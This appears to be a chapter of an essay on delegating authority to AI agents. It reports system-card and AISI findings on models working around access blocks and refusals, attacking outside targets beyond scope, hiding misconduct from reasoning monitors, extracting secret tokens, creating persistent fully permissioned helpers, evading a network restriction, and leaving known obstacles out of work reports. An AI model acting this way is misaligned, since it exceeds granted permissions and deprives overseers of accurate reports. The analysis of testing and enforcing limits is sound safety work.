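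Other tests in the system card began just after the model had met an obstacle. When an "access denied" error or similar warning blocked it, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the block in 64% of runs and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 19%. When a second AI system refused permission for a command, Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra never did. These tests ran without the extra safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and the warnings mostly concerned low-stakes matters.

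The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave GPT-6 Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where the internet appeared to be available by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. In the runs most likely to produce these attacks, the model always considered the scope of its task in its written reasoning, but often went beyond it anyway.

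AISI also found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out these attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In OpenAI's own cybersecurity test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The two tests gave the models different incentives to attack, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. GPT-6 Astra also often suspected that AISI's environment was simulated, and nobody knows how much this affected its behaviour.

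A company writing a delegation schedule has good reason to list prohibited actions explicitly, given the difference between 60 and 2. Because two still remained, it also has good reason to block the prohibited actions.

To estimate behaviour in ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. It had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final turn of every conversation, with the earlier turns unchanged and another AI model simulating the connected software. A monitor then checked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

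GPT-6 Astra's rate is about one in 1,600 tasks. If each such action cost $10,000, the expected loss over 10,000 tasks would be about $63,000, so even at this low rate these actions could cost more than the ordinary errors in the earlier example. In one case, a user wanted to know why a service was sending duplicate notifications, and the model extracted the service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. In another, the model set up an hourly helper with every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. The second case could do more harm over time because the helper would keep using those permissions after the original task ended.

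The fall from 73 to 34 may overstate the improvement. The monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to reveal misconduct in its reasoning. The new model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test (in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8%), but leaving those runs out did not remove the gap. GPT-6 Astra received more flags than its predecessor for searching for credentials, which is how PocketOS's agent found a powerful token.

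Outside attackers can also exploit an agent's authority. Gray Swan, a security firm, tested the models with 1,810 prompt injections. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can make many more than 15 attempts on an agent that reads supplier emails all day, unless the company notices and blocks them.

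Newer models are not always better at respecting limits. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Another regression in the autumn of 2026 led the company to withhold a model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also fell short in telling users what work it had done.

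In testing, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but says the original Wall Street Journal report did not name the evaluations. Without the names or failure rates, customers cannot tell how often the model overstepped.

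The same model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. When an agent is blocked, it has to decide whether the obstacle is a minor technical problem or a limit that somebody set on purpose.

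The expected-loss calculation helps explain why no single level of persistence works for every task. Suppose answering a question from the agent takes $2 of a clerk's time. If a wrong guess costs $50, the agent should ask whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above 4%. If a wrong guess costs $2 million, it should ask whenever the chance is above one in a million. A model trained to ask less often because most questions waste time could become more useful for the first kind of decision and dangerous for the second.

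OpenAI similarly advises developers using GPT-6.2 Astra to tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check before taking irreversible or destructive actions, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. This is sensible as long as the agent knows which actions are reversible. On 24 April, for example, PocketOS's agent would have needed to know how Railway handled deletions.

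OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the delay as time to establish stronger safeguards. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI therefore seems to have reversed GPT-6.1's decline in staying within scope, but not to have solved the problem with reporting.

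### When acting can be safer

A company can have good safety reasons to let an agent act. The limits on an agent can apply in the same way to every case, while a clerk approving invoices late in the day may miss an error she would have caught in the morning. If her login lets her pay £20,000, an advisory tool that misleads her can cause a larger loss than an agent that can pay only £5,000.

Reviewers also make errors. Suppose they catch 44% of wrong outputs and mistakenly object to 10% of correct ones, as experts did when checking ratings of teaching videos. In the example of 10,000 cases with 2% errors, the uncaught errors would cost $5,600. The reviewers would also object to 980 correct outputs, which would cost another $4,900 if each objection caused $5 of delay and rework. The total of $10,500, not counting the reviewers' pay, is more than the $10,000 loss with no review.

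Delay can be expensive too. If a thief is using a stolen card, an agent that freezes it in a second may save more money than a better-informed employee who gets to the case six hours later. If the agent was wrong, the customer can have the card unfrozen, so the mistake does little harm compared with a theft.

More autonomy does not reliably lead to worse results. Trumpler and colleagues tested their measure of autonomy in a simulation of the beer distribution game, in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. They found only a weak link between an agent's autonomy and its company's costs. Companies further from the final customer benefited from more autonomy, while those closer to the customer did worse. A company cannot use a simulated game to decide how much authority to give a real purchasing agent, but the result suggests that the right amount depends on the agent's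 job.

Agents can also leave fuller records than people do. A system can log every document an agent opens and every command it sends, while a clerk usually records only her approval. These logs make it easier to find every case affected by a mistake and correct them together.

But logs do not prevent the first loss. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating companies' agents, says that a log can show what happened without showing that a limit was enforced. If a $75,000 payment needs approval, the company has to know that the system will hold it until the approval arrives. Monitoring can also be slow. When an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint. OpenAI said the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

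The argument for letting an agent act is therefore strongest when cases are numerous and similar, ordinary software can enforce the important limits, and someone can reverse most mistakes. It is weaker when a good decision depends on facts outside the records, such as conditions in a patient's home or the reason for a supplier's complaint, because the agent can stay within its limits and still make the wrong decision.

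### Testing the claim on one task

OpenAI's tests compare one model with another, so they cannot show whether an agent would do better than a company's own staff. A company could find out by randomly assigning similar cases to staff working alone, staff using an advisory tool, or an agent with enforced limits. Reviewers who did not know how each case had been handled would then check the outcomes.

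A company that runs a trial to compare a tool that advises with an agent that acts should measure the total loss in each group, including review expenses, delays and harm to outsiders. If it counted only the number of errors, an arrangement that made fewer but much larger mistakes would look better. It should also use its normal reviewers with their normal workload, since close supervision during the trial might make them more attentive than usual.

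If one arrangement makes errors in 2% of cases and another in 1%, the company needs about 2,300 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large customer service department could collect that many in a few days.

A trial of this size would almost certainly miss an action that happens once in 100,000 cases. By the rule for clean audits described earlier, the company would need about 300,000 cases without a disaster to be reasonably confident that the true rate was no higher than that. At 10,000 cases a month, this would take 30 months, and the vendor would probably have changed the model by then.

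The company can instead test the limit directly. It could set up a copy of its systems with invented data, give the agent the same kind of credentials it has in live use, and have a tester use those credentials to send the forbidden commands. The copy should refuse a payment above the cap, a series of smaller payments that together exceed the daily limit, and a deletion that nobody has approved. Sure also recommends replaying the same action after circumstances change, for example to check that a payment goes through once a manager approves it and fails again after she withdraws approval.

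These tests cover only the dangerous actions someone has thought of, so the company should keep independent backups and continue to review a sample of cases. It should repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates the agent or a connected system changes, since the old cap might not cover a new payment function in that system.
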